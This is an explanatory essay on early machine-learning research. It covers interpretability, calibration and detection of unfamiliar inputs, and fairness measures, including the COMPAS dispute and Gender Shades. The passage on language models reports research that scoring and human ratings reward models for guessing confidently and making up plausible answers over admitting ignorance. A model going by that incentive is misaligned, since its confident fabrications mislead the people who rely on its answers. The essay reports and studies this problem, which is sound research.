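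Bau's experiment is stronger evidence than Szegedy's because it counts the units that match a list of concepts. It misses any unit that responds to a concept not on the list, though, and the rotation test covered only one layer of one network. A longer paper by the same group, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), kept the conclusion that units are significantly more interpretable than chance would predict. The two findings could both be partly true. *Feature Visualization* reported that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than units did. One likely reason units seemed interpretable more often is that a ReLU acts on each unit separately, which encourages features to line up with units during training.

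Word vectors have no ReLU, so their individual entries have no special status. A word vector is a list of numbers, typically a few hundred long, that a program assigns to each word on the basis of the words around it. Each word gets one vector, however many meanings it has. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked what happens to a word such as "tie", which can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. They found that the vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its separate meanings would have had:

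$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{tie1}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{tie2}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{tie3}} + \cdots$$

Arora and colleagues proved, in a simplified model of how people produce text, that the vector for a word with two meanings is a weighted sum of a vector for each meaning, where each weight is the share of the word's uses that have that meaning. They said the meanings lie in superposition, because both occupy the same vector.

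Researchers merged pairs of unrelated words into made-up words and trained new vectors to test whether each made-up word's vector was close to a predicted sum of the two original words' vectors. With 1,000 merged pairs, the cosine similarity between the new vectors and the predicted sums was 0.91 for one method of making word vectors and 0.72 for another, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. With 30,000 pairs, the figures were 0.77 and 0.75 respectively, so the rule is approximate.

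Separating the meanings is harder than detecting the mixture, because a vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues solved this by looking for a single set of building blocks for the whole vocabulary:

$$v_w = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_{w,j} A_j + \eta_w, \qquad \text{with at most } k \text{ of the } \alpha_{w,j} \text{ nonzero}$$

Each $A_j$ is a direction, and $\eta_w$ is the error left over. Each word may use only a few directions, and there are far fewer directions than words, so many related words have to share each direction. A direction for clothing, for example, should help describe "shoe", "jacket" and one meaning of "tie". The team used about 2,000 directions. This technique, sparse coding, came from neuroscience and image processing.

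Arora's result suggested another answer to the dispute, that meaning may lie along particular directions that are neither single units nor random mixtures, and that an algorithm can find them. But the result concerned simple word vectors and did not show that deep image networks work the same way.

### What carried over

Current work on language models uses versions of both sparse coding and probes. A sparse autoencoder, a common tool since 2023, rebuilds each activation vector from one layer as a sum of a few directions from a very large set, much as Arora's method rebuilt word vectors. Researchers then label each direction by looking at the text that activates it most. Erhan's team tried to improve on a similar procedure in 2009, and researchers still have the same difficulty deciding what the examples have in common.

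In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Lee Sharkey and colleagues treat this approach as the leading way to break a network into parts but list serious weaknesses. The rebuilt activations are imperfect, so a model that runs on them performs worse. The method also assumes that a network stores concepts as directions, which may not always be true.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than features from sparse autoencoders did, and it cut back its work on autoencoders. These probes were much like those Alain and Bengio had described in 2016. In December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team said it was moving away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It would instead choose problems that matter for safety, measure progress on concrete tasks and try simple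 methods first.

Words with several meanings can still mislead the usual measures of superposition. If a unit responds to words about both lending and rivers, these measures count it as superposition of two unrelated concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, argue that the unit may simply be responding to the word "bank". In language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, they found more overlap between uses of the same word with different meanings than between different words with the same meaning, so the measures partly detect shared spelling. In sparse autoencoders, 18 to 36 per cent of features also blend different senses. Arora's word vectors had to blend senses because each spelling had only one vector, but a language model can use the surrounding words to separate them. Ait Hou and Hwa traced the effect to at most 1 per cent of a model's activation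 dimensions, and filtering it out made edits to the model's stored knowledge more selective.

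## Could networks tell when an input was unfamiliar?

The wolf classifier that relied on snow worked only on photographs that resembled the 20 it had learned from. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. A model may still answer correctly on unfamiliar data, but if it doesn't, its confidence should at least drop so that a person or another system can take over. Before 2018, researchers repeatedly found image classifiers that gave wrong answers with high confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

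### Dataset bias

Some of the evidence predates AlexNet. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to guess which of 12 popular image collections a photograph came from. Random guessing would be right 8 per cent of the time, but the best version was right 39 per cent of the time and was still improving with more training images. The collections covered different subjects, such as cities or countryside, which might explain the result, so they repeated the test with cropped pictures of cars from five collections. The classifier was right 61 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. The cars still differed between collections, with many racing cars in ImageNet, for instance, and mostly side views in Caltech-101.

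They then trained car classifiers on each of six collections and tested each classifier on all six. They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images that contain a car above images that don't. It averaged 53.4 per cent when the training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5 per cent when they didn't. The classifier trained on Caltech-101 fell from 96.9 to 26.7 per cent. But two of the classifiers trained to find people scored higher on the other collections than on their own, probably because some collections are easier.

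Part of the trouble is that a classifier also learns what a car is from pictures without cars, and no collection can include examples of everything that isn't a car. Torralba and Efros warned that a poor sample of these pictures could make classifiers overconfident. None of their classifiers was a deep network, so the study shows a problem with the data that deep networks later learned from. They also complained that almost no researchers tested a classifier on a collection other than the one it was trained on.

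### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, looked for images that mean nothing to people but get a confident label from a network. Their search imitated evolution. It kept the highest-scoring image for each category, picked one of these at random, changed it slightly and ran the result through the network. The new image replaced the current best in any category where it scored higher. In one version each pixel changed separately, which produced something like television static. In the other, a small formula computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns.

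Fewer than 50 rounds of static produced unrecognisable images for every digit that a network labelled with at least 99.99 per cent confidence, although it misread only 0.94 per cent of ordinary handwritten digits. A version of AlexNet was harder to mislead with static. After 20,000 rounds, its median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet categories was 21.59 per cent, although 45 categories had an image above 99 per cent. Patterned images reached a median of 88.11 per cent after 5,000 rounds, about the same as natural photographs. Following the gradient, much as Simonyan's team had done to visualise categories, also produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99 per cent confidence.

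Many of the patterned images contained one distinctive feature of the category, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball" or a grid of buttons for "remote control." Nguyen and colleagues argue that a classifier learns only where the boundaries between categories lie, so the region it assigns to "baseball" can extend far beyond any real picture of one. An image deep inside that region gets high confidence even if it resembles nothing in the training data. A model that also estimated how probable the image was could flag it as unfamiliar, but in 2014 such models did not work well on images as large as ImageNet's.

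Retraining gave mixed results. When the team added 9,000 fooling images to ImageNet as an extra category, the network's median confidence on newly evolved images fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. On handwritten digits, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference. The search also still worked when the team averaged three networks of different designs, finding images classified with at least 90 per cent confidence for 231 of the 1,000 categories.

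These images came from a deliberate search, so they don't show how a network behaves on unfamiliar inputs that turn up by chance. To study that, researchers needed a way to measure whether a network's confidence is accurate.

### Measuring calibration

A classifier has good calibration if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 predictions made at 80 per cent confidence, about 80 should be correct. If $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted category, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the stated confidence, perfect calibration means

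$$\mathbb{P}\big(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p\big) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

A test set rarely contains many predictions with exactly the same confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), therefore sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ equal ranges of confidence, or bins, and compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin $B_m$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

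Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions and there are two bins:

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 40 | 40% | 14 (35%) | 5 points |
| Above 50% | 60 | 90% | 45 (75%) | 15 points |

The ECE is $0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.6 \times 0.15 = 0.11$. A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. If ten digits are equally common, a classifier that gives each digit a 10 per cent chance for every image is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the digits apart. Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out within a bin, which lowers the ECE.

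### Newer networks and temperature scaling

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that this was no longer true. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.85 per cent for LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, and 16.53 per cent for a more accurate 110-layer network.

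Deeper and wider networks tended to have worse calibration, even when they classified better. Batch normalisation and weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights) were also associated with worse calibration. Guo and colleagues offer a plausible cause, though they don't claim to have shown it. Once a network gets almost every training image right, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. In one training run, error on test images fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the loss on the same images got worse, because the network's probabilities were becoming less accurate.

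Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit $z_k$ by one number $T$ before the softmax and takes the largest resulting probability as the confidence:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Defensive distillation used the same temperature parameter during training. Guo and colleagues do not change the trained network, and choose the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on held-out images. If two categories have logits of 6 and 2, the confidence in the first is 98 per cent at $T = 1$ and 88 per cent at $T = 2$. The highest logit stays the highest, so none of the network's answers change.

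| Network | Data | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-100 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Averaging network, 3 layers | Reuters news stories | 0.85% | 0.91% |

The news classifier had little calibration error to remove. A more flexible method, which learned a matrix of adjustments, overfitted the held-out images. It left the 110-layer network with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 25.49 per cent on CIFAR-100, higher than before the adjustment.

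Temperature scaling assumes that the held-out images and later inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. It lowers confidence on every input by the same rule, so it does little to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. If a patch of static gives two logits that differ by 10, setting $T$ to 2 reduces its confidence only from 99.995 to 99.3 per cent, still above the 88 per cent in the example above. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison from 2019 in which both accuracy and calibration got worse under distribution shift.

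### Dropout at test time

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that people were wrong to read softmax probabilities as confidence. Far from the training data, the gap between logits can keep growing, so the top softmax probability can approach 100 per cent without good reason. They wanted to know how much the prediction would vary among all the networks that fit the training data about equally well.

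Their method uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training to reduce overfitting. Engineers normally stop doing this once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, run the same input through the network $N$ times and average the outputs $\hat{y}_n$:

$$\bar{y} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \hat{y}_n$$

When a network is run several times on the same input with dropout left on, so that different units are randomly switched off each time, the spread of the outputs around their average indicates the network's uncertainty. "Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) proved that training with dropout approximates a Bayesian calculation, which assigns probabilities to many possible functions and updates them on the data. The method works on any network trained with dropout, and ten runs can be enough.

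In one demonstration, they gradually rotated a handwritten 1. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. On the images in the middle, a single run could give a confidence close to 100 per cent, but across 100 runs the probabilities varied over almost the whole range. On all ten standard prediction tasks they tried, such as predicting house prices and the strength of concrete, their method gave the true answers a higher probability than two specialised Bayesian methods did, though sometimes only slightly.

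Those tasks used familiar data. On unfamiliar data, the spread depends on the network's design. With ReLU units it grew as inputs moved away from the training data, but with tanh units, whose output levels off, it stayed within limits. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell of DeepMind, who were proposing a rival method, trained a network on handwritten digits and gave it pictures of letters. Dropout still produced high confidence on some of the letters.

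### The highest probability as a warning

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used a much simpler method. They took the highest softmax probability for each input and treated a low value as a sign that the input was unfamiliar or the answer wrong. Comparing these probabilities across inputs was informative even though the probabilities themselves were misleading. A digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91 per cent, but it usually gave real digits an even higher one.

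They scored the method by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher value than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. An AUROC of 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC | Average confidence on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
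| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 90% | 91% |
| Handwritten digits | Typed characters | 85% | 92% |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |

The two language rows come from a network that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. The method did worst on weblogs. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that these texts are unusually close to the training data, so the low score partly reflects how little had changed. Still, small shifts may also be the hardest for people to notice.

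A detector with a high AUROC can still make many errors at the cut-off chosen for use. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reports that when the cut-off was set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, the baseline also accepted 34.7 per cent of unfamiliar ones. An improved method, which widened the gap between the two sets of scores, reduced this to 4.3 per cent. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the baseline as "nontrivial to surpass" as a general-purpose method, though Hendrycks co-wrote the survey, so this is not an independent assessment.

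Hendrycks and Gimpel cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and say that estimating when a model is wrong is "of great concern to AI Safety". The DeepMind team cites the same paper on the harm overconfident mistakes can do. These citations show that researchers on this topic were reading the AI risk community's agenda within months of its publication. They don't show that fear of catastrophe motivated the work, so Hendrycks remains a borderline case. A NASA fellowship and a Google fellowship supported the earlier work on fooling images and dropout, and Guo's team thanked the National Science Foundation, the Gates Foundation and the US Office of Naval Research.

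### Ensembles

The method that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed trains several networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and averages their probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x)$$

Here $M$ is the number of networks. The method relies on training to make the networks agree on familiar inputs while leaving them free to differ on others. If one network is 95 per cent sure that a strange shape is a 3 and another is 95 per cent sure that it is an 8, their average gives each digit a probability of about 50 per cent.

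On familiar ImageNet photographs, using ten networks instead of one cut the error rate from 22.2 to 18.7 per cent, and five networks achieved most of the gain. The probabilities also improved, with the loss on test images falling from 0.959 to 0.789. The evidence on unfamiliar inputs is mostly in graphs. Adding networks made the averaged predictions on letters much less confident, and confidence fell faster than with dropout. The same happened when networks trained on house numbers were given photographs of objects.

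The ensemble method fails when all the networks make the same mistake. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, so disagreement could not be used to identify it as unfamiliar. The same weakness let fooling images succeed against an average of three networks and adversarial examples succeed against Goodfellow's ensemble of twelve. Ensembles also multiply the computation needed to train and run a network by the number of members.

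### Removing the shift

Another approach is to make unfamiliar data look familiar to the network. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), by Ganin and Lempitsky, assumes an engineer has images with labels from one source and images without labels from the place where the network will be used. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) develops the method further.

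The network has three parts. A feature extractor turns an image into a list of numbers, a label predictor uses those numbers to name the object, and a domain classifier uses them to guess which source the image came from. The domain classifier does much the same job as Torralba and Efros's dataset-guessing program. Training improves both classifiers as usual but changes the extractor's weights $\theta_f$ to help the label predictor and hinder the domain classifier:

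$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right)$$

Here $L_y$ is the loss on the labels, $L_d$ is the loss on the source and $\eta$ is the step size. The minus sign before $\lambda$ makes the extractor work against the domain classifier, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. In practice, the engineer inserts a layer that leaves its input unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the backward pass, so ordinary software can train the model. If the domain classifier cannot tell the sources apart after training, a label predictor trained on one source is more likely to work on the other.

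The method isn't guaranteed to work. *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019), a survey, reports the objection that matching the two sources with a single domain classifier ignores the groups within them. The extractor could match cats from one source with dogs from the other and confuse the domain classifier just as well. The method also needs images from the new setting in advance, so it can help with shifts that engineers expect but not with unexpected ones, when a reliable drop in confidence matters most.

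### Language models

In a language model, the counterpart of a confidently mislabelled image is a fluent false statement, or hallucination. Calibration has not simply worsened as models have grown, although the 2017 results might have suggested it would. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work by Kadavath and colleagues which found that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) nevertheless concludes that language models systematically overestimate the chance that their answers are right. Both can be true, because choosing among fixed options is a much narrower task than writing an answer from scratch.

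Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that both training and testing contribute to hallucination. If a model cannot distinguish some false statements from facts, it will produce some of the false ones. Most standard tests then reward guessing, because they award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" even when $p$ is tiny.

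The loss that classifiers and language models usually minimise in training does not have this flaw. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call it a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. Tests could come closer to this by deducting points for mistakes. If a wrong answer lost three points, a guess with probability $p$ of being right would earn $p - 3(1-p)$ on average, which is above zero only when $p$ is more than 75 per cent.

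Later training on human ratings can add to the problem. "On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale" argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so the training rewards making up a plausible answer more than admitting ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, explain why a model would guess, but they do not measure how much hallucination would disappear if the scoring changed. Some would probably remain. They want to change the scoring of the existing benchmarks that dominate the leaderboards, because adding separate tests for hallucination would leave the reward for guessing in place.

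## What did fairness research find, and is it safety research?

An error rate or calibration figure for a whole test set can hide large differences between groups of people. Fairness researchers look for these differences and ask whether they are justified. Some had studied discrimination by classifiers since at least 2008, but the field grew quickly only around 2016, when machine learning was already influencing decisions about loans, jobs and bail. They found that models learn stereotypes from their training data without anyone intending it, and that two sensible definitions of fair treatment can conflict so that no realistic model satisfies both.

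### Stereotypes in word vectors

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied a popular set of word vectors learned from Google News articles, which represents each word as 300 numbers. Differences between such vectors often capture relationships between words. Subtracting "man" from "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "queen", so a program can complete "man is to king as woman is to" by simple arithmetic. The same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

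This famous example is weaker evidence than it looks. Programs that solve these analogies usually exclude the words in the question from their answers, because the nearest vector is often the word they started with. "Computer programmer" was therefore probably not an available answer, and "homemaker" was only the closest remaining word.

The team's other evidence is better. They measured where occupations fell on the line between "she" and "he". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were closest to "she", while maestro, skipper and protege were closest to "he". People hired online rated how stereotyped each occupation was, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with these positions. The positions also agreed closely (0.81) with a second set of vectors, which another method had learned from web pages, so the pattern was not specific to one newspaper collection.

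To remove the bias, the team first needed a more reliable gender direction than one pair of words could give. They took ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. Principal component analysis then gave a single direction, $g$, that accounted for most of the variation in the ten differences. For every word that ought to be neutral, they deleted the part of its vector $w$ that lies along $g$ and rescaled the result to length 1:

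$$w \leftarrow \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w - (w \cdot g)\,g \rVert}$$

If a vector had only two entries, 0.6 and 0.8, and the first lay along the gender direction, they would become 0 and 1. A further step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only in gender, which leaves "babysit" equally close to both. To decide which words may keep their gender, the team picked 218 by hand with the help of dictionary definitions, then used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the 3 million words and phrases.

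To test the method, they had a program generate analogies between "she" and "he" and asked ten people to judge each of the top 150. The share that at least half of the raters called stereotyped fell from 19 per cent to 6 per cent after the correction. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on standard tests of word vectors hardly changed.

### Hidden or removed?

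Three years later, Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the bias was still there. They took the 5,000 words that had leaned most strongly towards one gender before the correction, trained a classifier on the corrected vectors of 1,000 of them, and used it to predict which way the other 4,000 had leaned. It was right 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 98.3 per cent on the original vectors and 50 per cent for guessing. When a program given no gender labels sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two groups, the groups matched the old gender leanings 92.5 per cent of the time. A rival method, which tried to keep gender out of most of the vector during training, did no better, as the classifier was right 96.5 per cent of the time on its vectors.

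The correction deletes one direction out of 300, so most words keep nearly the same neighbours as before. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed such links between supposedly neutral words and called them indirect bias. By their measure, gender accounted for 67 per cent of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". They reported only examples of reduced indirect bias and said the effect was hard to measure properly.

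Gonen and Goldberg tested the most biased words, so their percentages overstate how strongly a typical word is still associated with gender. Some of the words would also group together without stereotypes, since nurses and caregivers do similar work. But whatever the reason for the grouping, a program that sorts job applications could learn from past hiring decisions to prefer applicants who use one group of words, and so favour men without using the gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but "does not determine it".

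As with many defences against adversarial examples, the inventors had improved the quantity they measured, but other researchers found that the underlying problem remained.

### Face analysis

Word vectors come from shallow models, but *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial services that labelled faces as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. According to their documentation, two of the three used deep learning. The paper appeared in February 2018, just after the period covered here, but the tests took place in April and May 2017. For the tests, Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist classified each member's skin type on a six-point scale.

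| Company | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% wrong | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Breaking the results down by skin type or by gender alone would have understated the problem. Microsoft's service misclassified 12.9 per cent of darker faces and 10.7 per cent of female faces, but 20.8 per cent of darker women. Existing test sets were unlikely to reveal such errors. Darker women made up 4.4 per cent of the people in one test set that the US government designed to be geographically diverse, so a system could have misclassified all of them and still scored above 95 per cent.

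Photographs from the African parliaments varied more in quality than the Nordic ones, which could have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which had consistent lighting and included both lighter and darker people. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8 per cent of the darker women in this set and no one else. The companies did not publish their training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru could not establish the cause. Only IBM reported confidence scores. For darker women, the group its service classified least accurately, the scores ranged from about 0.75 to 1, which was too high given that it classified only 65 per cent of them correctly.

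### What would count as fair?

Audits like this one compare error rates, but a developer who wants to build a fair system needs a definition of fairness. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, explain that removing a protected attribute, such as race or sex, from the data fails because other facts about a person often reveal it. Demographic parity would require a bank, for example, to give loans to the same share of each group. The bank could meet this requirement by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other. If one group defaults more often, the requirement would also forbid a perfect predictor.

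They proposed equalised odds instead. Let $Y$ be the true outcome (1 if the person would repay), $\hat{Y}$ the decision (1 for a loan) and $A$ the person's group. A decision rule satisfies equalised odds if, for both values of $y$,

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y)$$

Under equalized odds, people who would repay a loan must have the same chance of getting one in both groups, and so must people who would default. A weaker version, equal opportunity, applies only to those who would repay.

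Hardt and colleagues also showed how to correct an existing classifier without retraining it. Suppose a bank lends to 80 per cent of the reliable borrowers in group A and 60 per cent of those in group B, and to 20 per cent of the unreliable ones in each. One correction is to refuse about 27 per cent of the approved applicants in group A at random, and to approve about 7 per cent of the refused ones at random. Group A's rates then match group B's, but nobody in group B is better off. Hardt and colleagues argue that making the bank bear the cost of poor predictions gives it a reason to collect better data on group B. Until it does, some reliable borrowers in group A are refused loans they would otherwise have received. The correction also requires the bank to know each applicant's group when it decides.

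Equal predictive value, also called predictive parity, is a different requirement. It looks at everyone who got a certain prediction and asks how often the prediction was right:

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=0) = \Pr(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=1)$$

Equalised odds requires that people with the same outcome be equally likely to get a given decision whichever group they belong to, and equal predictive value requires that a given decision be equally likely to be correct in both groups. Both seem like requirements a fair system should meet.

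### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 these two requirements collided in a public argument over COMPAS, a score used in American courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It runs from 1 to 10, and a score of 1 to 4 means low risk. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked public records for new offences over the next two years. Its methods article, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, includes the counts behind these figures:

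| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher risk, and white reoffenders were much more likely than black ones to have been rated low risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, answered that a higher-risk rating meant nearly the same thing for both groups, as the last row shows. In its *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, equivant, the company "unequivocally rejects the ProPublica conclusion of racial bias". Its own validation study had also found that the score ranked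 white and black defendants about equally well. Given one defendant who reoffended and one who did not, it scored the reoffender higher 69 per cent of the time for white defendants and 67 per cent for black defendants.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that both sides could be right about their figures. Let $p$ be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the predictive value, FNR the miss rate (reoffenders rated low risk) and FPR the false positive rate. Then

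$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

The equation follows from counting people. Suppose the predictive value is 0.6 and the miss rate 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, half reoffend, and the score flags 325 of those 500. For 60 per cent of those flagged to be reoffenders, it must also flag about 217 people who won't reoffend, which is 43 per cent of the other 500. In the second group, 30 per cent reoffend, and the score flags 195 of those 300. It must then also flag 130 people who won't reoffend, which is 19 per cent of the other 700.

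No adjustment to the score can remove this gap while keeping the predictive value and miss rate equal, unless the score makes no false positives. Equalising the error rates would instead make the predictive value unequal. If both groups had a miss rate of 35 per cent and a false positive rate of 30 per cent, 68 per cent of flags would be correct in the first group and 48 per cent in the second. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for calibrated scores at about the same time.

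The equation also shows how much of the COMPAS gap comes from the difference in base rates. If the score had had the same predictive value (0.61) and miss rate (37.4 per cent) for each group as it had for defendants overall, the false positive rates would have been about 42 per cent for black defendants and 26 per cent for white ones. That 16-point gap is roughly three-quarters of the actual gap of about 21 points. The gap can still do harm, whatever its cause. Chouldechova shows that if a higher rating brings a heavier penalty, the average difference in penalty between two groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in how often they get that rating. If a higher rating added 18 months to a sentence, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve nearly four months longer, on average, than white ones who would not.

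ProPublica's COMPAS data contain a mistake that went unnoticed for three years, although researchers used the data in many papers. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped people it could not follow for two years unless they had reoffended, which left 998 extra reoffenders in the data. Removing them cuts the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent but barely changes the false positive and miss rates, so ProPublica's main complaint still holds. The correction has a larger effect on the predictive values that Northpointe relied on. Putting the corrected rate into Chouldechova's equation lowers the overall predictive value from 0.61 to about 0.52, so nearly half of the people rated higher risk did not reoffend within two years.

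### Hiding an attribute from a network

Some researchers tried to build fairness into what a model learns. In 2013, Richard Zemel and colleagues proposed converting each person's data into a representation that hides the protected attribute but keeps as much other information as possible. Any classifier that uses only this representation will make favorable decisions at the same rate for each group (demographic parity), even if it wasn't designed to be fair.

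Christos Louizos and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks in 2015 with a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses each input into a short code and a decoder learns to rebuild the input from it. The decoder also receives the person's group as a separate input, so the code doesn't have to include that information, and a penalty reduces how much of it the code includes. The same year, Harrison Edwards and Amos Storkey trained a network against an adversary, a second network that learned to predict the protected attribute from the first network's representation. This is nearly the same as domain-adversarial training, with the person's group in place of the image's source.

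These methods inherit the problems of demographic parity, which Hardt and colleagues criticised for sacrificing accuracy whenever the outcome is related to the group. It is also hard to know whether the attribute has been removed, because when one adversary fails to find it, a different adversary, or the same one trained differently, might still recover it. Gonen and Goldberg expected a later adversarial method for word vectors to leave gender recoverable, since it used the same definition of bias, but they didn't test it.

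Deep learning was a small part of fairness research. COMPAS is a score based on a questionnaire and criminal records, Hardt's correction treats the model as a black box, and Chouldechova's result would hold even if a person made the predictions. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that only a handful of fairness studies had looked at computer vision, the first field in which deep networks became the dominant method.

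### Is it safety research?

The best case for calling fairness research safety research is that it studies systems whose objectives differ from what people want. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but they only have records of who was caught. ProPublica counted an offence if it led to a booking in jail, and Northpointe's own validation study counted arrests that led to charges. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a model that predicts arrests perfectly will still be wrong about conduct. More data of the same kind will not help, and a more capable model would only learn the habits of the police more exactly, so the problem meets the test of mattering more as systems improve. The finding about word vectors also meets that test, because anyone who corrects an unwanted trait in a more capable system will need to know whether the trait is gone or only harder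 to measure.

On the other hand, a risk score only gives a judge a number, and the harm it does depends on how many courts use it and how much weight judges give it. The AI risk community worried about problems that come from systems pursuing goals on their own, and the COMPAS dispute involved no such system. Better training also reduces some fairness failures. In a 2019 paper, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested new versions of the three face services and found much lower error rates for darker-skinned women.

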